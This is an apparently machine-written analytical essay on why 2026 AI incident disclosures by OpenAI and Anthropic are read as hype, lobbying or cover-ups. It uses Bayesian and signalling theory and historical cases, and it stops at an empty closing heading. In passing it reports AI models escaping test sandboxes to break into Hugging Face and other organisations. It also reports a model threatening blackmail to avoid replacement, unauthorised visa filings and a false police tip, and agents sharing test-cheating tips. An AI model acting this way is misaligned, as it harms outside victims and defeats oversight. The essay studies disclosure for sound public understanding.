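# Why AI safety incident disclosures are read as hype, lobbying or cover-ups

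## What gets disclosed, and three ways of doubting it

An AI incident disclosure is an account, published by a company, a government or an outside evaluator, of an AI system behaving dangerously or of people misusing one. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, published a series of these accounts in the second half of 2026, and many readers distrusted them. Some saw them as advertising, some as an attempt to shape regulation, and others as admissions that left out the worst part.

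On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test of hacking ability, had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The announcement drew opposite complaints. Two days later Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, gathered reactions for the newspaper The National. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement a masterclass in marketing but also thought it played the incident down, since OpenAI had presented a break-in as a "partnership" with the victim. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that promotes AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product has eaten through its container, a situation in which nobody would stop to admire the chemical. Other technical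 readers believed the account, including the programmer Simon Willison, who retold it with some relish in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

Whether OpenAI made the event look too large or too small depends on what sort of thing it was disclosing.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Some disclosures are findings from staged tests. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a 120-page system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test that made headlines. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They then prompted it to consider the long-term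 consequences of its situation. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and resorting to manipulation, so the result shows that the behaviour can occur but is almost no evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. In a later post on simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) described its results as what turns up when researchers actively look for misbehaviour under controlled conditions, and a reader who misses that qualification will mistake them for a measure of how often models misbehave.

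Other disclosures concern incidents in the world. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) gives a mild example. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form but could not load it. It found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, none of which the department processed.

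People confuse these two kinds partly because many of the 2026 incidents began as staged tests. In the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, reaching a production database in one of them.

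Other disclosures report misuse by outsiders. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists one that Anthropic released on 10 September 2026, about people who had bypassed its safeguards to carry out or attempt cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance and weapons development. Official categories have treated misuse inconsistently. In an earlier presentation, NIST proposed grouping misuse with malfunction, separate from attacks on the AI system itself. The October definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. The distinction affects blame, because a misuse report presents the company as having caught someone else, whereas in a control incident the company's own system crossed the boundary.

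The last kind of disclosure is a warning about future models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow down because AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Such a warning offers an argument and a forecast, but readers have no log or victim to check it against. That makes it the easiest kind of disclosure to doubt, and much of the general dispute over AI "doom" is only about this kind. Arguments that work against a warning may not work against an incident report, and vice versa.

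### The documents and their readers

An incident post is usually the first thing a company publishes about a real event, often while its investigation is still running. A technical report follows weeks later. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident ran to 37 pages, and on the same day two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page third-party assessment (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Threat reports cover misuse. Governments also issue notices. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing.

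These documents reach people their writers may not have had in mind. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, argued that only a small minority, specialists like himself, need the information in a system card. The general public learned about the Opus 4 card from headlines about blackmail. Security specialists want technical evidence they can use, and the title of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) sums up their complaint. AI researchers want transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed one to find out whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or its subagents had drifted from its aims.

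Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks the "rogue AI" framing spreads because journalists on deadline repeat it. Officials care about who notified whom, and when. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the EU's AI Office received a report from OpenAI on the Hugging Face hack, judged it insufficient and opened an investigation. Investors read the same texts with a share listing in mind. So when OpenAI wrote that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a defender could reasonably take the phrase as a warning, and an investor could reasonably take it as a product description.

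### The three readings

The three common suspicions are all claims about why somebody published. They are not, in the first place, claims about what happened.

The hype reading is that a report exaggerates danger to advertise how capable the product is. Serazio, a professor of communication, gives a careful version in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that a system able to end civilisation can presumably handle office email. He grants that the risk may still be real and that the sales pitch may be unintentional. Allowing for an unintentional pitch makes his claim much easier to defend, because a claim about a warning's effect, rather than its motive, doesn't require showing that anyone was dishonest.

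In the lobbying reading, a company publishes a report to win rules that favour it. The best-known statement of this view came from David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

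In the cover-up reading, a report is late, partial or worded to hide how bad the event was. This reading gained support in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents turned a wiki site into a message board for tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI replied that the episode resembled others it had already made public, and that the industry has no standard for what to disclose.

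Another suspicion is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a version of this point about military AI in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). This suspicion applies mainly to warnings about future models, and hardly to a company's account of its own break-in.

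A doubter who holds all three readings at once can explain anything a company does. Publishing quickly can be read as hype, waiting as a cover-up, and asking for a law as lobbying. Each reading is more useful on its own, because a doubter who holds only that one should expect some things and not others.

| | Hype reading | Lobbying reading | Cover-up reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Prompt and prominent, close to a launch, funding round or share listing | Close to a bill, a hearing or an official decision | Late, often after a victim, reporter or regulator has found out |
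| Amount of detail | Plenty on what the model can do, little that would let an outsider deflate it | Most on the dangers that the favoured rule would address | Little on causes, dates and who knew |
| Policy requests | None needed; an offer of the product is more likely | Specific, and harder on rivals than on the company | None, or a plea to let companies set their own standards |
| Later corrections | Downwards: the model did less, or had more help | Either way, though the danger keeps matching the request | Upwards: more victims, earlier dates, more warning signs |

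The entries are tendencies, and an honest company can produce some of the same signs. Timing is the easiest to misjudge, because the delay can be measured from the event or from its detection. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police learned of it in early October, more than two months after the event but only days after detection. A long gap between event and detection suggests weak monitoring. Only the gap between detection and disclosure bears directly on concealment, although a company that monitors badly also avoids some awkward disclosures.

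Missing detail also has innocent explanations. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts in July, saying it had to protect the organisations its models had broken into. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

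Upward corrections also need careful reading. Anthropic's July post covered three incidents, and the company later disclosed a fourth, from January, which its first review had missed. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while compiling material for METR's outside review. The increase is consistent with a cover-up, but the way Anthropic found the transcripts is at least as consistent with an incomplete search. The original post also doesn't fit the hype reading well, because Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities.

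A company's policy requests need not be for more regulation. A week after OpenAI's announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That is ordinary lobbying, but a story about the model hacking another company is an odd way to win support for a quick rollout.

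### Too large and too small at once

Reading a disclosure as hype implies that the incident was less serious than the company reported, while reading it as a cover-up implies that it was worse, so a critic apparently has to choose between the two.

A single report can exaggerate how capable the model was and play down how careless the company was, so critics don't have to choose between the two charges. The phrase "the model went rogue" does a little of both. Most of OpenAI's critics in July made roughly this argument. Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the announcement was publicity first and an apology second, and that the real story was reckless testing with poor monitoring. Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, said OpenAI got to show off frightening capability while presenting itself as the responsible adult.

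OpenAI does not seem to have exaggerated its models' capability much. Hugging Face had already described an attack by an autonomous AI agent on 16 July, before it knew whose agent it was. The models were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that had been public since May. Willison quotes its results, in which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had solved 120 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 157. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already given reason to think such an attack was within reach.

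The critics have a better case on carelessness. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In its August technical report, as Forlini summarises it, the company added that it had not known of the breach until a week after it happened, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The July statement was not false, but it would have given readers too favourable a view of OpenAI's monitoring.

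### Motive and truth

None of this required settling why OpenAI published its post, because GPT-5.5's score in May would be the same even if the whole post were an advertisement. The post did invite other defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models, which is at least some evidence of a marketing motive.

Logicians call the opposite inference *ad hominem*. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* defines the fallacy as criticising the character or circumstances of the person who advances an argument instead of trying to disprove it. The circumstantial variety, which applies here, infers "this is false" from "they profit if we believe this". It is just as invalid when companies use it against their critics. Sacks is a venture capitalist with his own stake in how the government treats AI firms, but his accusation against Anthropic could still be correct.

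Defenders of the companies can make the same mistake in reverse. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the hype, distraction and capture stories are all false, partly because AI company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and partly because experts with no company ties are just as worried. This is decent evidence that the leaders believe what they say about the long-term danger, but it does not show that any particular incident post is accurate or complete, since people who believe in the danger can still leave out an embarrassing date.

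Motive matters when a claim rests on somebody's word. Readers can assess an argument with public premises regardless of who makes it, but much of an incident report is testimony about logs, alerts and decisions that outsiders cannot see. If a company would have published the same statement whether or not it was true, the statement should change a reader's beliefs very little. The reader should then fall back on what they already had reason to believe, not assume the opposite. Someone who discounts OpenAI's word entirely still has Hugging Face's account and the benchmark scores, and has no grounds for concluding that the attack was invented.

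A suspect motive is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, particularly evidence that only the interested party has. For the Hugging Face incident, that means the dates of the first alerts and the instructions OpenAI gave its agents. The August report supplied many of the dates but, according to Forlini, left out the prompt.

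## Theory: when a report from an interested party should be believed

A report is weaker evidence when the company's motive for making it is suspect. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, lets a reader calculate how much weaker. To apply it, the reader needs to know how common serious incidents are, how often the company reports the ones it has, and how often it reports one when nothing serious has happened. Nobody knows these numbers for any real AI company, so the values below are only illustrative.

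### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of a grave incident in any given quarter. A candid company reports 90% of its incidents and raises a false alarm in 2% of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, it has 100 incidents and reports 90 of them, and it raises 18 false alarms in the other 900 quarters. So 90 of its 108 reports are true, and a reader who sees one should be about 83% confident that something grave happened.

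If an exaggerating company has a real incident in 100 of 1,000 quarters, reports 95% of those incidents, and also raises the alarm in half of the quiet quarters, it issues 95 true reports and 450 false ones. A reader who sees one of these reports should be only 17% confident that it is true.

Most readers don't know whether a company is candid or exaggerates. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should end up at 28%, much closer to the exaggerator's figure than to the candid company's, because exaggerators publish far more reports, 545 against 108 over the same period. The arrival of a report alone should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the company exaggerates from one in two to about five in six.

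The same calculation is shorter in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{incident}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{no incident}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{incident})}{P(\text{no incident})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{incident})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{no incident})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the report is as evidence. It is 45 for the candid company (90% divided by 2%) and 1.9 for the exaggerator (95% divided by 50%). *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal "neutral" when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, which makes the ratio 1.

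Even the exaggerator's ratio is above 1, so its report should still raise the reader's belief, from 10% to 17%. A reader who dismisses the report as hype should not become more confident that nothing happened, unless the company is more likely to publish in quarters without an incident than in quarters with one. That is a much stronger claim than people normally mean when they call a report hype. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of real incidents that the company reports. If the exaggerator started reporting every real incident, its report would raise belief only to 18%, but if it cut its false-alarm rate from 50% to 10%, its report would raise belief to 51%.

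The same calculation works for silence. The candid company stays silent in 10 of its 100 bad quarters and 882 of its 900 quiet ones, so the chance that a silent quarter had an incident is about 1%. For a concealing company that reports only a fifth of its incidents, 80 of the bad quarters are silent and the chance rises to 8%. That is only slightly below the 10% the reader started with, so this company's silence provides almost no reassurance.

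| Kind of company | Reports a real incident | Reports when nothing grave happened | Chance of an incident, given a report | Chance of an incident, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1% |
| Exaggerating | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Concealing | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
| Candid or exaggerating, equally likely | 92.5% | 26% | 28% | 1% |

The 53% for the concealing company is probably too low, because it was calculated as if a company that hates bad news raised false alarms as often as a candid one. If it raised only two false alarms in the 900 quiet quarters, 91% of its reports would be true, a higher share than for the candid company. So readers who suspect hype should discount a company's reports and take some comfort when it reports nothing, while readers who suspect a cover-up should believe the incidents it admits and worry about those it hasn't disclosed.

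### Talk that costs nothing

The example treats reporting rates as fixed habits, but real companies choose their words knowing that readers will discount them. The standard treatment of this problem is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending the message and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

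Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Readers want to react in line with the true severity. The company wants them to react as if the incident were 10 points worse, because a worse incident makes its product look more capable. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between readers' actual reaction and the reaction it wants. The company can't credibly state an exact number, because if readers took "50" at face value, it would say "50" when the truth was 40, and readers would learn to subtract 10.

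The company can still communicate credibly with two words, say "minor" for anything below 30 and "serious" for anything above. Readers treat "minor" as 15 and "serious" as 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true severity is exactly 30, the company wants readers to react as if it were 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. With a bias of 5 points, the company can use three words credibly. With a bias of 25 points or more, it can't use even two, and readers should ignore the message.

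Economists call that last outcome "babbling". *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the two extremes. Talk can reveal everything if sender and receiver want the same thing, but it is no more informative than babbling if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

If the company instead wants the incident to look 10 points milder, the boundary moves from 30 to 70. In both cases, the word the company prefers covers most of the scale. "Unprecedented" is therefore vague when it comes from a company with something to sell, while "minor" from the same company is fairly informative. When a company has something to hide, "limited impact" is vague and "serious" deserves attention.

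This is hard to apply to AI companies because readers may not know in which direction a company is biased. The same post reaches investors, who might like a capable model, and regulators, who might dislike an uncontrolled one. Readers can therefore infer less from its wording than if they knew which audience the company had in mind.

### Why silence should unravel, and why it often doesn't

The theory gives much more reason to believe claims that can be checked. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold anything from no apples to 100. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, because the buyer will eventually count the apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the box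 has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. The seller anticipates this and states the true number.

This argument is known as unravelling. The company with the best record discloses it to stand out. The best of those still silent then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. As Harbaugh and To (2005) summarise the result, firms must disclose even bad news to avoid the suspicion of having worse. An AI company that admitted to "fewer than ten" affected customers could expect readers to assume nine. A company that profits from seeming dangerous would gain by disclosing dangerous capabilities, so readers would take its silence about one to mean that the model lacks it.

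Milgrom reached the same conclusion with a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but not falsify them. The buyer's best attitude is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is full disclosure. This result depends on the buyer being able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. In a second case, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones up to that limit. This is closer to the position of someone who reads a short incident post, or three pages of a 120-page system card.

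Companies sometimes withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't hurt their business. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains this using the example of managers who withhold earnings forecasts. Investors may not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news. Investors can't fully punish silence without also punishing managers who have nothing to disclose.

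Suppose an internal review could find anything from a disaster to a spotless record, with every result equally likely, and the company wants to look as safe as possible. If readers think there is a 50% chance that the company has done such a review, it gains by hiding the worst 41% of results. That share falls to 24% if they are 90% sure and 9% if they are 99% sure. The company stops gaining from hiding results only when readers are certain that it has done the review.

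A company that monitors its models badly has a better excuse for silence than one that monitors them well, which gives companies an incentive to monitor badly. Evidence that a company *must* have information weakens that excuse. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms hide less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. An evaluator who can confirm that a test took place on a certain date therefore puts pressure on the company to disclose, even without knowing the result.

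### What makes a statement expensive to fake

When nobody can check a claim directly, a sender can still earn belief by doing something that a dishonest sender would find too hard to be worthwhile. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 model, as Milgrom summarises it, talented workers signal their talent to employers by getting more higher education than others do. The degree could work as a signal even if it taught nothing useful, provided that less talented workers found it harder to get.

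A dishonest sender has to lose more by sending the signal than an honest one does, and this difference matters much more than the size of the loss. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units to a company. A candid company loses 3 units of staff time by releasing its full logs, but a company with a doctored story would lose 20 because the logs would expose it. Only the candid company releases its logs, so readers can conclude that a company that does so is candid. If both companies lost only 3 units, both would release their logs and readers would learn nothing from the release.

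The common argument that nobody would admit to something embarrassing unless it were true is weaker when the admission could also benefit the company. Admitting that a model escaped its test environment hurts a company's standing with regulators and customers, but it might also attract investors who are impressed by what the model can do. If the second effect is larger, the company gains overall from the admission, as the hype reading supposes. Admitting that nobody looked at the alerts for a week is much better evidence of candour, because it impresses no one.

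Legal liability can deter lying. A false statement in a securities filing, for example, can bring penalties that a true one doesn't. But the law can also punish a company for the incident itself, and companies that successfully hide their incidents escape that liability while candid ones face it. Only penalties for false or missing statements help readers tell candid companies from those that hide incidents.

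Checkable detail also makes lying riskier. Grossman contrasts a doctor who names a medical school and a class rank with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague for anyone to prove false. In an incident report, dates, the number of systems affected and the names of the tests are like the class rank, because a log or a witness could contradict them. Details about what only the company can see are easy to invent, however long the report.

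Another party who holds the same facts helps a reader most. The exaggerating company's report left the reader with a 17% probability that the break-in was real. Suppose the supposed victim also announces a break-in, and such victims announce 80% of real break-ins and mistakenly announce one 1% of the time when none occurred. The likelihood ratio of 80 raises the probability to 94%, even though the company is no more honest. This calculation requires the victim to have found out independently. Hugging Face met that condition in July 2026, when it described an attack by an AI agent before it knew whose agent it was.

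A second informed party can make the first more forthcoming or less. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied senders who share an audience. One sender's openness can encourage the other's when concealing or falsifying information is costly, but when disclosing it is costly, each may leave disclosure to the other, and the audience can end up worse off than with a single sender. An AI company and a cloud provider might well hold back in this way if both face large legal bills for publishing.

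Most real statements fall somewhere between an apple count and pure talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, treats the two as ends of a continuum, where a statement's position depends on how much the sender loses by lying. When that loss is moderate, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear. In an industry where other companies exaggerate, readers will also discount an honest company's plain description and think the incident was smaller than it was.

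Inflation can also backfire. Harbaugh and To show that when the audience has some information of its own, the weakest senders with good news gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make the sender look weak. Readers who already know a model's benchmark scores may wonder why its maker is so keen to publicize its dangers. Harbaugh and To conclude that the sender does better if a third party breaks the news or a rule requires everyone to disclose.

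### How a society turns a risk up or down

In most of these models a sender addresses a reader directly, but a real disclosure reaches most people through reporters, officials, campaigners and friends. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which everyone who passes on a message strengthens some parts, weakens others and adds something new. They call the people and organisations that do this "stations", including the scientist who first assesses the risk.

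Stations can also make a risk seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include smoking and indoor radon, which kill many people but worried few at the time. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was an extreme case of amplification. Kasperson and colleagues expected its radiation would probably kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and heavy costs to nuclear companies around the world.

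Kasperson and colleagues explain much of the difference by an event's "signal value", meaning what it seems to portend. A train crash can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that nobody is in control and that worse may follow. It is rational to consider signal value as well as damage. The 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model filed in 2026 did hardly any damage, but they are evidence about how often such models act outside their instructions.

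The reactions also affect competitors. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers celebrated, until worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25% for all producers. If people react to AI the same way, a company that frightens them about its own model will also frighten them about AI in general and may not gain on its rivals. This complicates any theory that an AI company publishes frightening reports to gain an advantage.

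Some evidence beyond anecdotes supports the framework. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* analysed 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification substantially shapes their social and economic impact, in ways that depend systematically on the characteristics of the risk. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew with retelling. But the framework describes reactions afterwards better than it predicts them. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it "fledgling" and did not claim that it could predict which events people would amplify.

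### The sheep farmers' memory

Hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, had to decide whether to believe official statements about radiation they could not measure. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on their grazing land. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* reports that the restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the UK. It also reports that the ministry first found Cumbrian lamb above the action level on 13 May, more than five weeks before the ban.

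Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). The scientists had relied on a model of clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid peat of the hills, caesium stays mobile, so it returns to the grass and gets back into the lambs. Many farmers had come to suspect that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door (formerly called Windscale), rather than Chernobyl. The scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes clearly distinguished the sources, at about two to one for Chernobyl and ten to one for Sellafield.

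When Wynne and his colleagues asked the doubters for their reasons, many talked about the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale and the secrecy that followed it. The interviewers at first thought this didn't answer the question, but then realised the farmers were explaining that they gave little weight to the current claim because of the authorities' record.

This is reasonable by the standard of the worked example. A reader who starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be candid or to exaggerate, and then catches it in one false alarm, should become 96% sure that it exaggerates, because exaggerators raise false alarms 25 times as often as candid companies. False reassurance works the same way. The weak step is treating the people who ran Windscale in 1957 and the agriculture ministry's scientists in 1986 as one sender, which is justified only to the extent that they shared habits and incentives.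 The same caution applies to a reader who distrusts AI companies because of what social media companies did.

The farmers were partly right. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the scientists' unqualified statement was wrong, although the admission falls well short of showing that Sellafield was the main source.

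The farmers also faced the problem Dye describes. They asked the ministry for pre-Chernobyl measurements from the high fells. The ministry first sent a document with only later data, then figures for the lowland coast. The farmers concluded that it was either hiding bad results or had never checked. Some suspected that it had avoided checking so that it would have nothing to hide.

Some of the farmers believed the scientists had known the truth all along, and some that the scientists were too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Wynne points out that these theories contradict each other if taken literally, but argues that at a deeper level both defended the farmers' identity as experts in their own trade. A simpler explanation is that the farmers were unsure which theory was right but saw that the official statement was unreliable under both. Critics who accuse an AI company of both recklessness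 and calculated marketing may be in the same position.

The farmers in Wynne's study were often right on points of fact. They warned, for example, that fencing hill sheep into test plots would make them lose condition and ruin an experiment, and the scientists later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book modelled on the study, overlooks this when it calls the book's results "hardly surprising" because local people had trouble understanding the science and distrusted experts. A better objection is that Wynne studied a place where the experts had failed badly. His study can show that it is sensible to judge officials by their record, but not how often people who do so reject a true statement.

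### Organisations that hide risks from themselves

The theory so far assumes that the sender knows the truth and decides what to say about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which that assumption was wrong. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. A presidential commission found that engineers had objected the night before and that managers had apparently broken rules to launch on time. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she chose the disaster because it looked like "a typical case of misconduct".

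In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she changed her mind in the archives, where apparent violations turned out to be NASA procedure. Members of the commission were angry that a manager had "waived" a launch constraint, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked the physicist Richard Feynman in the booster charts, also appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle. Engineers and managers had together accepted a little O-ring damage, then a little more, using each successful flight to justify the next.

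People inside NASA knew about the damage but not how serious it was. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. By the time the matter reached the top, it was covered in two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had been left out. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work hides a danger from the people who could act on it, without anyone intending to. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan finds the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA had set up a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the safety staff at its individual centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

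Structural secrecy is therefore a serious alternative to the cover-up reading. It could explain why Anthropic's first review missed the January break-in, but so could deliberate concealment followed by a convenient discovery. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to help her distinguish the two, and readers of a company blog post have nothing comparable. Both explanations can also apply to the same organisation. NASA did not tell the commission that engineers had raised objections on the eve of the launch, and the commission had to find out for itself.

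Whether a company misses incidents by accident or suppresses them hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know how likely a hidden incident is. If the company reports nothing, the chance is the same 8% whether it overlooks four-fifths of its incidents or suppresses them. The difference matters a great deal for blame and for the remedy, because a penalty for lying does nothing about people who sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

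### Critics who amplify the hype

Critics are amplification stations too. Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its technology but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow applies the idea to Meta. Meta has told investors that it is astonishingly good at getting people to buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

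The magazine Motherboard connected criti-hype to AI in its podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, and admitted to being fond of criti-hype itself. Vinsel objects to criti-hype partly because it wastes attention. In a 2024 follow-up, summarised in *Start Where the Pain Is* from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he criticises researchers who publicly condemn technology's harms and then study whatever emerging technology is fashionable, even when hardly anyone uses it yet.

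Vinsel's argument works best against forecasts. Whether a critic is amplifying hype depends on whether the company's claim is inflated, and calling the criticism criti-hype doesn't show that it is. In 2021, AI agents breaking into other companies' servers were hypothetical. By 2026 it had happened, and people who repeated the story were passing on news. Criti-hype about a real incident is still possible, for instance if a critic describes a model that guessed weak passwords as an unstoppable hacker.

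### Where the economists and the sociologists disagree

Both groups think it reasonable to judge a statement partly by who makes it, and neither would be surprised that a confident assurance from an interested party persuades few people. They differ on repetition. Kasperson and colleagues observe that people believe a claim more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. In Bayesian terms, this is a mistake if the sources all rely on one press release. A reader who counts three news stories based on the same exaggerator's post as three independent reports will arrive at 43% when the right answer is still 17%.

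Kasperson and colleagues also write that there is no "true" risk as opposed to a socially distorted one. This is defensible if risk includes everything people care about, such as fairness and who is to blame, but it can't be right about the factual core of an incident report. Whether Claude reached another organisation's production database doesn't depend on how people interpret the report.

The most practical disagreement is about how a company should win back belief. On the economists' account, it should give itself more to lose by lying, through penalties, checkable claims and outside witnesses. Wynne's list of the criteria by which the farmers judged experts includes whether predictions come true, which an economist would accept, but also whether the experts admit mistakes, take criticism and respect what other people know. A union representative told the interviewers, "When a scientist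 says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

These two kinds of advice can conflict. If a company faces heavy penalties for any error, its lawyers will remove guesses, apologies and admissions of ignorance from its incident reports. The remaining sentences may be more accurate, but the report will sound much like the official statements the farmers had learned to distrust.

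## Experiments on interested sources and admitted failures

Both kinds of advice rest on assumptions about how people react to speakers who have something to lose or who admit mistakes. Psychologists have tested these assumptions since the 1960s, mostly on students who read about invented lawyers, politicians and defendants. The experiments measure what people believe, and a technique that makes an honest speaker more persuasive may do the same for a dishonest one.

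### Speaking against one's own interest

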